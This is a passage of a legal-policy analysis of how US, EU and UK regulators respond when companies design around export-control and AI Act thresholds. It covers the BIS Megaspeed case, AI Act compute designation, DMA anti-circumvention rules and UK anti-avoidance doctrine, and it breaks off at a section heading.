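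On 9 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) again suspended its rule expanding end-user controls for affiliates, this time until 10 January 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no policy reason for the delay and says that BIS did not consider the comments on the rule. But the timing suggests a link to the US-China trade talks. On the day of the extension, China said it would extend its own suspension of a ban on certain exports to 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the American extension to the truce.

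During the suspension, the Entity List does not automatically stop a listed company from buying through an unlisted subsidiary, although other controls may still cover the sale. BIS estimated that the first year of suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications. The suspension probably affected more sales than that, since many sellers would turn a customer away rather than apply for a licence that BIS was likely to refuse.

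BIS can also loosen a control by leaving the licence requirement in place and approving more applications. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The Justice Department publicized the Houston smuggling case, which involved the same chip, that same day. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth. For each product, the total processing power an exporter sent to China could not exceed half of what it supplied to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

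The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, for which BIS had required a licence nine months earlier. The administration could defend the change as a policy decision to keep Chinese customers dependent on American chips. But both smugglers and honest exporters could see how far the government's view of which chips are dangerous had shifted.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Discretion can also benefit a company under investigation, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether officials had good reasons for their decision. The most prominent example is Megaspeed, a Singapore data center operator that was an Nvidia partner.

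The Departments of Justice and Commerce gave their account of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments did not say that Megaspeed had broken the law.

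What happened next is disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report on the episode. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Commerce official told Reuters that Nvidia contacted the investigators directly in August 2025 and asked to meet one of them. Nvidia told the investigators that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had said the company could communicate with them.

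That sequence does not show that Nvidia caused the halt. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed sources told the Times that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Agencies often pause a civil inquiry while prosecutors pursue a criminal one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent separately complained that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had for months favored putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported on 13 November. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings by majority vote. The other members come from State, Defense and Energy, and Treasury joins where appropriate. The three departments Bessent named would therefore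 have had a majority only if Treasury had a vote on Megaspeed.

House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 November whether his department had let Nvidia "interfere with enforcement activity", and requested documents by 1 December. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of failing to protect national security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that senior Democrats on two other committees had opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia. None of these lawmakers has published a finding. BIS told Reuters that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws.

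BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List later that month. American companies now need a licence to sell them technology (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*), and BIS will presume that it should refuse one. BIS listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting chips. In the listing, BIS does not say that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

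A listing requires only a risk, so BIS did not need to wait for proof of a crime. A lack of evidence is therefore a weaker explanation for the delay, though officials may have wanted to avoid disrupting the criminal case. Nvidia's decision to stop selling in June 2025 reduced the harm from waiting, but it did not bind other suppliers. The public record doesn't settle whether the delay was justified.

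A court is unlikely to settle it either, since nobody can sue to force BIS to list a company or prosecutors to charge one. Congress is better placed to investigate. The Democrats who wrote the letters were in the minority in November 2026 and generally could not issue subpoenas on their own, but their party will control both chambers from January 2027.

### Fair notice

Courts become more involved when an agency punishes someone than when it declines to enforce. The FCC's dispute over swear words on television returned to the Supreme Court in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The agency had adopted a stricter policy in 2004 and applied it to Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC and its stations about $1.24 million over brief nudity in a 2003 drama. The Court set aside the findings against Fox and ABC because they had no fair notice of the stricter policy when they aired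 the programs.

An agency can't make up for a lack of notice by promising to be lenient. The FCC had promised not to punish Fox for the old broadcasts, but the Supreme Court did not think that was enough. The agency still had the legal power to count the broadcasts against Fox later, and its finding against Fox could damage the company's reputation.

Fair notice is mainly a problem when an agency makes new claims about past conduct, such as the assertions about past data center deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. An agency that closes a loophole through enforcement should apply its new view only to conduct after a public announcement. The drawback is that everyone who used the loophole before then keeps the benefit.

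### Jury trials for fines

Agencies also have less control over fines than they once did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used an in-house judge to impose a $300,000 penalty on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager it accused of misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), six justices held that he had a constitutional right to a jury, because the charge closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud.

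Appeals courts soon disagreed about how far the ruling reaches. In 2025 one threw out a $57 million FCC fine against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data, while another upheld a similar fine of about $47 million against Verizon. The second court reasoned that Verizon could have gotten a jury trial by refusing to pay and waiting for the government to sue to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases.

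Unlike the FCC, BIS can argue that its penalties fall under an exception to the right to a jury trial. In *Jarkesy*, the Court accepted that Congress can let officials decide some matters without a jury, including certain immigration and customs cases, where Congress has long had unusual control over foreign commerce. Export licensing looks similar. But in *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor* (2025), an appeals court refused to apply the immigration exception to penalties on a farm that employed foreign workers, because the case too closely resembled a contract dispute. BIS would therefore have a stronger case for avoiding a jury when it fines a company for shipping without a licence than when it fines one for lying about a customer, which resembles fraud.

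The same distinction would matter to a domestic AI regulator. A fine for misleading the public in a safety report would probably require a jury trial if investors or customers could bring a similar claim. A fine for skipping a required test might not, because it has no obvious counterpart in older law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision.

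### Staff and political reversal

A small agency can easily send a letter, but it can't inspect thousands of servers overseas. BIS's total budget for the 2025 financial year was about $191 million, while the accounting charge Nvidia took on its H20 chip alone was more than twenty times that. In the early years of the chip controls, one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Even a well-staffed agency needs the host government's help to inspect sites abroad, as BIS did when it inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers.

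Smugglers can exploit limited staffing because their profit on one large shipment may exceed the fine multiplied by the small chance of getting caught. Large penalties help only if detection is reasonably likely. By contrast, most honest companies comply with a published threshold without an inspection.

Discretion is also easy to reverse. Several of BIS's restrictions in 2025 lasted only weeks or months during the trade dispute with China:

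| Restriction | Imposed | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20 | Letter in April 2025 | July 2025, when the government told Nvidia it would grant licences |
| Licence requirement for chip-design software sold to China | Letters in May 2025 | July 2025, when BIS withdrew the letters |
| Affiliates Rule | Interim final rule in September 2025 | November 2025, when BIS suspended it |

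Publishing a restriction as a regulation does not by itself protect it from reversal, as the Affiliates Rule shows. BIS can suspend a rule nearly as quickly as it can withdraw a letter because ECRA exempts both from the usual procedure. Most other agencies would have to propose the suspension and take comments, or show good cause for skipping that step, and opponents could sue.

Frequent reversals weaken a control even while it is in force. A buyer who expects the government to lift a restriction can wait, and a supplier has less reason to pay for expensive checks on its customers. A Chinese company that expects a new restriction can stockpile chips while licences are available.

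### When discretion can make up for weak authority

Discretion is most powerful against a company that needs something from the agency. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The companies could have made serious arguments in court, but they wanted the licences more than a ruling. BIS used the same kind of pressure when it warned that some existing data centers could face "future export restrictions".

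This kind of pressure can produce results that the agency could not justify under the best reading of its statute. That helps against evasion, but officials have the same power when their legal theory is wrong or their purpose is unrelated to evasion. The pressure also doesn't affect smugglers, who never apply for a licence.

A domestic AI regulator might have no licences to withhold. Suppose it sends a letter telling the two companies that split a training run to add their computing operations together. If they refuse, the agency has to bring a case, and a judge will independently decide what "trained using" means. The letter would put the companies on notice, but it would not strengthen the agency's reading. The agency might persuade them to settle and promise to count the combined total, but that promise would not bind other companies.

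Not enforcing a rule can even weaken an agency's position in court, as ATF found when the Supreme Court cited its earlier approvals of bump stocks. Years of silence do less damage than a written statement that conduct is lawful, but a company could still cite the silence as a sign that the agency never thought it had the power to act. An agency that leaves a workaround alone because it lacks staff should say so publicly and add that it still considers the conduct illegal.

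## How do EU regulators adapt, and what stops them?

The European Union never had an equivalent of Chevron deference. Its courts decide for themselves what a law means, but they give more weight to the law's purpose than US judges now do. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also gives the European Commission (the EU's executive) several ways to regulate a model built to stay under a threshold. The Commission's main difficulty is procedural, because it must choose the right legal instrument and the most powerful one usually takes months to come into force.

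### How EU courts review a regulator

A company can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court in Luxembourg and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Neither court has to accept the Commission's reading of a law. When a case depends on a complex technical or economic assessment, the judges look only for a manifest error. Even then, the Court of Justice said in Commission v Tetra Laval (2005), a merger case, judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion. The Commission must also hear the company and give reasons.

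US courts likewise defer more on facts than on law. EU and US judges differ more in how they interpret a law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the common methods as the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It adds *effet utile*, the principle that judges should read a law in a way that gives it practical effect. In CILFIT (1982), the Court of Justice also told judges to consider how EU law has evolved by the time they apply a provision, whereas a US judge looks for the meaning a statute had when Congress passed it.

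In Sturgeon v Condor (2009), the EU's Court of Justice relied on a law's purpose to extend it beyond its text. The law promised compensation to passengers whose flights were cancelled, but only meals, hotels and similar help to those whose flights were delayed. An airline could therefore save money by calling a day-long disruption a delay. The court held that passengers who arrive three hours or more late can claim the same compensation, because the law aimed to protect passengers and both groups lose time. A US court that followed the bump-stock ruling would probably have left that change to the legislature.

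### Abuse of rights

EU courts also have a general doctrine against artificial arrangements. In 1987 a German company, Emsland-Stärke, exported potato-starch products to Switzerland and collected export refunds, which are subsidies for selling outside the European Community. The goods then came straight back, unaltered and by the same means of transport. The company had met every formal condition for the refunds.

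In Emsland-Stärke (2000), the Court of Justice set a two-part test. First, the objective circumstances must show that the company observed the formal conditions but the purpose of the rules was not achieved. Second, the company must have intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially. A national court could infer that intention from, for example, collusion between the exporter and the Swiss buyer.

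The doctrine is weaker when a regulator wants to punish someone. The Court said that repaying the refund was not a penalty, and that a penalty would have needed "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". It repeated this in Halifax (2006), a value-added tax case, where it also accepted that a business may choose a structure that limits its tax bill.

A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a computing threshold has used less computing, so its position is hardly artificial. The doctrine would fit better if a developer set up two shell companies and had each do half of one training run. The Commission could then probably treat the two halves as a single run and apply the law's duties to the resulting model, but it could not impose a fine based on the doctrine alone.

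### The AI Act's computing threshold

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves.

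Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law uses computing power as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. About 3,250 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would reach that figure in 90 days. When the law was new, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

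Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut it by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

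Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the values a model learns), the size and quality of the training data, the computing used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is the model's reach, which is presumed to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons.

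| Means | Provision | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on the threshold | Articles 51(3) and 97 | Change the 10^25 figure for everyone | Parliament and the Council can block it |
| Designation | Article 52(4) and Annex XIII | Put one model under the extra duties | The provider can challenge the decision in court |
| Delegated act on the criteria | Articles 52(4) and 97 | Change the list in Annex XIII | Parliament and the Council can block it |
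| Guidelines | Article 96 | Explain how it reads the Act | They bind neither courts nor companies |

### Pressure to raise the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. These developments can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can build a dangerous model with less computing, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because ordinary models start to exceed it.

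So far most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). An internal Commission note from early 2026 prioritized reviewing the threshold that year but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, with tens of models expected to pass 10^25 within months, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The amendments that Parliament and the Council passed in July 2026 did not change it.

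A higher threshold would let the Commission concentrate on fewer models, but it would also make designation more important. If the figure rose to 10^26, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would escape the presumption, despite being far larger than any that escapes it now. Putting off work on the designation criteria is therefore a mistake if the Commission plans to raise the threshold.

### Guidelines on modified models

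The Commission can respond most quickly through guidelines, because it can rewrite them without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Its 2025 working paper suggested that a model might count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines of 18 July 2025 raised the threshold to 10^23, together with a test of what the model can generate.

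Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat such a change as likely if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, the cutoff is instead one-third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

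CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding but form the basis for enforcement. They still restrict the Commission to some extent. In Dansk Rørindustri (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and may breach legal certainty or equal treatment if it departs from them without good reason. A developer that relied on the one-third test could use that ruling to challenge a fine, but not to stop the Commission from changing the guidelines for the future.

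### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

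Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, including through its source code. It can also require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can fine a provider merely for refusing an information request. Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which partly protects a company that followed a reasonable reading of an unclear rule.

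The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These early steps do not test how the Commission would deal with a design-around.

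Staffing is a weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office should have adequate resources, but the EU's normal budget process determines the amount.

Those amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mostly concern AI systems, meaning products, such as chatbots, built on models. The AI Office now has exclusive power over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. The Act previously referred only to a system and a model from the same provider, so a group that put its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another could have argued that the AI Office was the wrong supervisor.

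For these systems, the AI Office can also inspect business premises, make a company's promises legally binding and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company refuses to comply. But where the law sets conditions on a specific power, the AI Office "may not circumvent" them by relying on a more general one.

Parliament and the Council also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes in the text of the Act, shows that they left the Commission's powers over the models themselves unchanged.

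### A model kept just under the threshold

Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^24 operations for its main training run to keep the model below 10^25. It then uses another 10^24 to generate artificial training data and fine-tune the model before release. Under the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose), both count toward the total. The total is therefore 1.05 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption applies and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.

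If a model's true training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations, the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk. It might rely on the model's benchmark results being close to those of the leading models, its ability to work autonomously and its number of business users. The developer could sue, but the judges would check the technical assessment only for manifest error and would not redo the assessment. The Commission would not need to reinterpret the law or prove that the developer meant to avoid the threshold.

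Designation works much like the letter BIS sent Nvidia about the H20, because both apply to one product and leave the general threshold in place. But the Commission must give reasons for a designation and publish a list of models with systemic risk, so competitors can see which models it considers capable enough to fall under the stricter rules.

The Commission first has to find out about the model. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold will not notify anyone, and a team of 36 cannot evaluate every model on the market. The Commission would also find it hard to defend a fine for the period before it designated the model. It could argue that the model had high-impact capabilities all along, but the developer would reply that the law was not clear enough about where the line was.

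A ruling on the online fashion retailer Zalando suggests how EU courts might treat disputes over whether a company meets a numerical threshold. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, puts extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando said it had about 30 million, a figure based on the share of its business that came from outside sellers. It could not tell which users had seen those sellers' goods. In September 2025 the General Court accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million. A court might likewise accept the Commission's estimate of an AI developer's computing if the developer keeps poor records.

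Splitting the work between two companies is also difficult. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and a second adds another 6 × 10^24, the second becomes a provider because its addition exceeds one-third of the original computing. The model's cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

The companies would do better to split the training unevenly. If the first uses 9 × 10^24 operations and the second adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, but the second company's addition is 28% of the original compute. Under the one-third test alone, the second company is not a provider, and the first never released a model above the threshold. The Commission could answer that the one-third figure is only an indication and that the test is whether the model changed significantly. If the second company worked on the first one's behalf, the Commission could treat all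 the training as the first company's. It could also revise the guidelines.

The hardest case is when a developer trains a very large model, keeps it private and uses its outputs to train a small one for sale. The computing used to produce those outputs counts toward the small model's total, but the Act leaves unclear whether the computing used to train the large model also counts. The Commission can avoid this question by designating the small model based on what it can do.

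### What the Commission cannot change alone

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law delegate to the Commission the power to change its "non-essential elements". Parliament and the Council must set the essential elements themselves. The Court of Justice explained the difference in Parliament v Council (2012), when it annulled rules that let border guards on patrol at the EU's sea borders board ships and hand people over to other countries. The Court held that the rules involved political choices and serious interference with people's rights, which only the legislature could authorize.

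A modest change to the 10^25 threshold is almost certainly non-essential, since the Act sets the figure, requires the Commission to update it and gives the reason for updating it. The Commission would have a weaker legal case if it cut the threshold so far that ordinary models fell into a class meant for the most advanced. It could not use a delegated act to put duties on companies that rent out chips, because the Act gives it no power to do so.

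The Commission has no delegated power to change the Act's list of banned AI practices. When "nudification" apps, which produce fake sexual images of real people, became widespread, Parliament and the Council had to amend the list themselves in the July 2026 amendments. The ban has applied since 2 December. To counter evasion, they also made it cover systems that were never intended for such images if producing them is a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

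Even when the Commission has the power to make a delegated act, it must wait for Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object under Article 97. Either can extend that period by another three months, and the act can take effect sooner only if both say they will not object. They can also withdraw the Commission's power at any time. BIS, by contrast, put parts of its first AI-chip rule into effect on the day it released the rule. A developer that learns the EU plans to lower a threshold has months to finish and release a model before the change, although the new threshold might still apply to that model.

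### The Meta and TikTok fee judgments

The Commission can also lose in court by choosing the wrong legal instrument. Under the DSA, it charges the largest online platforms an annual supervision fee based partly on their number of users. Meta and TikTok complained that the Commission's method was flawed and produced disproportionate fees, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025).

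On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the companies' fees for 2023. The Commission had put its method for counting users in annexes to those decisions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). Because the method was an "essential and indispensable element" in calculating the fee, the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act. The Commission had adopted a delegated act on the fees in March 2023 and could have included the method there. According to eucrim's summary, the General Court objected on grounds of institutional balance, because the Commission had bypassed a procedure that gives Parliament and the Council a say.

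The word "essential" has a different effect here than in Article 290. The fee method did not need new legislation, but it was too important for the Commission to decide on its own.

The companies gained little money. The Court found no error in their duty to pay and kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure. According to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025), the Commission said the ruling required only a formal correction. The losing side had two months and ten days to appeal on points of law. If it did not appeal, the 12 months would end in late November 2026.

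An AI developer could use the judgments if the Commission tried to lower the 10^25 threshold through guidelines. The Act requires a delegated act for that, and a fine based on a threshold set only in guidelines would probably fail. But the Court's willingness to keep the decisions in force helps a regulator that responds quickly to a workaround and gets the procedure wrong. A US court can also leave a faulty rule in place while the agency repairs it, though it often strikes the rule down.

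### An express ban on circumvention

The AI Act has no general article against circumvention, unlike the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers". Article 13 of the DMA forbids companies to split up their services to stay below the thresholds that would make them gatekeepers. It also forbids gatekeepers to undermine their duties through contracts, technical means or interface design. The ban on splitting services applies only if the purpose is circumvention, while the ban on undermining duties depends only on the effect of the conduct.

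When the Commission decided in September 2023 which Apple services to regulate, Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that only the iPhone version had enough users. The Commission treated Safari as one browser because people use it for the same purpose on every device. Apple had not divided Safari to escape the DMA, so this was a dispute about how to count rather than a proven case of circumvention. It still shows that a good definition can make an anti-circumvention article unnecessary.

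Meta's response to the DMA was closer to a design-around. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to get users' consent before combining their personal data across its services. Meta let Facebook and Instagram users choose between consenting and paying a monthly fee for a version without ads. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had not offered users an equivalent service that used less of their data. The Commission based the fine on the consent duty in Article 5 rather than on Article 13, which forbids offering choices in a non-neutral way.

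That choice makes legal sense because the DMA lets the Commission fine a gatekeeper for breaching the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7, but does not list Article 13 among the punishable breaches. If the Commission finds circumvention, it can order specific measures and then fine the company for ignoring them. This fits the principle in Emsland-Stärke that penalties need a clear legal basis. An express ban on circumvention is therefore more useful to the Commission for changing a company's conduct than for punishing what the company has already done.

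### Catch-all export controls

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for anything on a common EU list. The Commission can update the list by delegated act, and in September 2025 it added items including quantum computers and some chip-making equipment. National authorities, rather than the Commission, issue the licences, and each member state sets its own penalties.

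A product designed to fall just outside the list may still need a licence under Article 4, a catch-all control. The national authority can tell an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use in weapons that left the EU illegally. The exporter then needs a licence, much as a US company does after an is-informed letter. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it and wait for the authority's decision. Member states can extend this duty to exporters that have grounds to suspect such a use.

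The catch-all is of limited use for AI chips going to China. Many commercial buyers have no known link to weapons of mass destruction, so an authority would often need to rely on the rule about embargoed countries. The Regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by certain formal acts, such as a Council decision or a binding UN resolution. The EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and governments can reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

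A member state can avoid that problem by controlling a product on its own. Article 9 lets national governments require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to control advanced chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the rules took effect about two months after it announced them. Other member states can apply a published national control to exports from their own territory, but they do not have to.

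This gives exporters a possible route around a strict authority, because a corporate group may have subsidiaries in several member states. The Regulation reduces the risk by making an authority consult any other authority that has recently refused a licence for an essentially identical deal, but the consulting authority can still grant the licence.

None of these controls clearly covers rented computing power. The Regulation defines exports to include sending software or technology abroad electronically, but it does not mention the remote use of hardware. Renting chips in a French data center to a Chinese company is therefore probably not an export under EU law. BIS's remote-access rule might still apply if the chips are American, in which case the French operator would have to apply for a US licence even though France does not require one.

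## How do UK regulators adapt, and what stops them?

The United Kingdom's problem is almost the opposite of the EU's. Ministers can rewrite many technical rules within weeks, and judges read laws in light of their purpose. But no UK statute sets out a safety framework for frontier AI models, so there are few rules on these models to adapt.

### What judges leave to regulators

UK courts, like EU courts, never had an equivalent of Chevron deference. A regulator that misreads a statute acts unlawfully even if its reading was reasonable, but it has more freedom when Parliament has used an imprecise word.

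The leading case is *Regina v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport Ltd* (1993). The Commission could investigate a merger of bus companies only if it affected "a substantial part" of the country, and the affected area had about 3% of the UK's population. A trial judge thought that was too small. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the part had to be important enough to justify an investigation, but not necessarily large. Lord Mustill warned against treating an inherently imprecise word as if it were precise. Reasonable people could apply the test differently, so the court would overturn the Commission's answer only if it was irrational.

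The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2015, after the Channel Tunnel operator bought ferries from the bankrupt company SeaFrance, whose former crew went back to work on them. The competition regulator decided this amounted to buying an "enterprise", which allowed it to review the deal. An appeals court called that conclusion irrational, but the Supreme Court restored it.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later applied the same word, "enterprise", to an AI deal. In 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology, without buying the company. The CMA reviewed the deal and cleared it. It did not need a new rule to do so, because it decided that the team and its know-how were an enterprise.

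### National security and the Shvidler judgment

Judges give ministers particular freedom on national security and foreign affairs. In March 2022 the Foreign Secretary froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman linked to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich. In London, the Transport Secretary detained a yacht whose ultimate owner was another businessman with Russian connections. Shvidler and the company that owned the yacht argued that the sanctions interfered disproportionately with their rights.

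The UK Supreme Court upheld the asset freeze by four to one and the detention unanimously in *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). Lord Sales and Lady Rose, writing for the majority, acknowledged that ministers can sanction people whom nobody accuses of wrongdoing, with potentially devastating effects. They held that a court must decide for itself whether the government has violated someone's rights. But they gave ministers a "wide margin of appreciation", reasoning that ministers are better placed to judge what might restrain Russia. The government only had to show that each measure made a plausible contribution alongside the others.

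Lord Leggatt, dissenting in *Shvidler*, saw no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and ending the war. Shvidler needed the government's permission to spend his own money anywhere in the world, even on food. Lord Leggatt thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they let ministers decide whether such a measure strikes a fair balance. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) likens his dissent to the one in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime case about detention without trial. Later judges accepted the *Liversidge* dissent as correct.

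Leggatt's objection is strongest on fairness to an individual, which judges routinely assess. The majority had the better argument on whether sanctions might influence Russia, since a court can hardly check that. An exporter that loses a chip sale has a weaker claim than a man who cannot use his own bank account, so a court would probably defer to ministers at least as much as in *Shvidler*. But that case was about whether ministers had used a power proportionately. If a company argued that export law did not cover its conduct at all, a judge would defer less to ministers in deciding that question.

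### Artificial schemes

UK courts developed their main response to artificial arrangements through tax cases. In W T Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners (1981), a company had made a taxable gain on a farm and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. It made two equal loans to another company it owned, then raised the interest on one and cut it on the other. It sold the more valuable loan at a profit that it claimed was tax-free, while its shares in the borrower fell in value by a similar amount. The House of Lords considered the steps together and found that the company had made no real loss.

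Holgate (2025), in *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates' Court*, explains that Ramsay applies the ordinary purposive approach to statutes. A court first works out what kind of transaction Parliament had in mind, then looks realistically at what happened. An arrangement does not fail just because someone wanted to avoid tax. But a court can disregard a step that has no purpose other than avoiding tax, and it can treat several steps as one if the parties planned them together at the start and then carried them out.

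The UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021) concerned business rates, a property tax. The owner of an empty building owes the tax, and the law defines the owner as the person "entitled to possession". To avoid the tax, developers leased empty buildings to shell companies, which they then dissolved or put into liquidation. The leases were legally genuine, but the Court held that Parliament could not have meant to tax a company with "no real or practical ability to exercise its legal right to possession". Parliament taxed empty buildings to encourage owners to bring them back into use, and the shell companies could not do that.

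Emeraldshaw, whose scheme was less extreme, let parts of a warehouse to an organisation called Space to Help (Yorkshire) for a nominal rent, relying on an exemption for charities. It then fenced off the site, demolished part of it and lined up commercial tenants. A district judge found that Emeraldshaw had kept control and still owed the tax. Holgate rejected the company's argument that *Hurstwood* covers only extreme schemes, such as those that abuse insolvency law.

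### Why Parliament added a general rule

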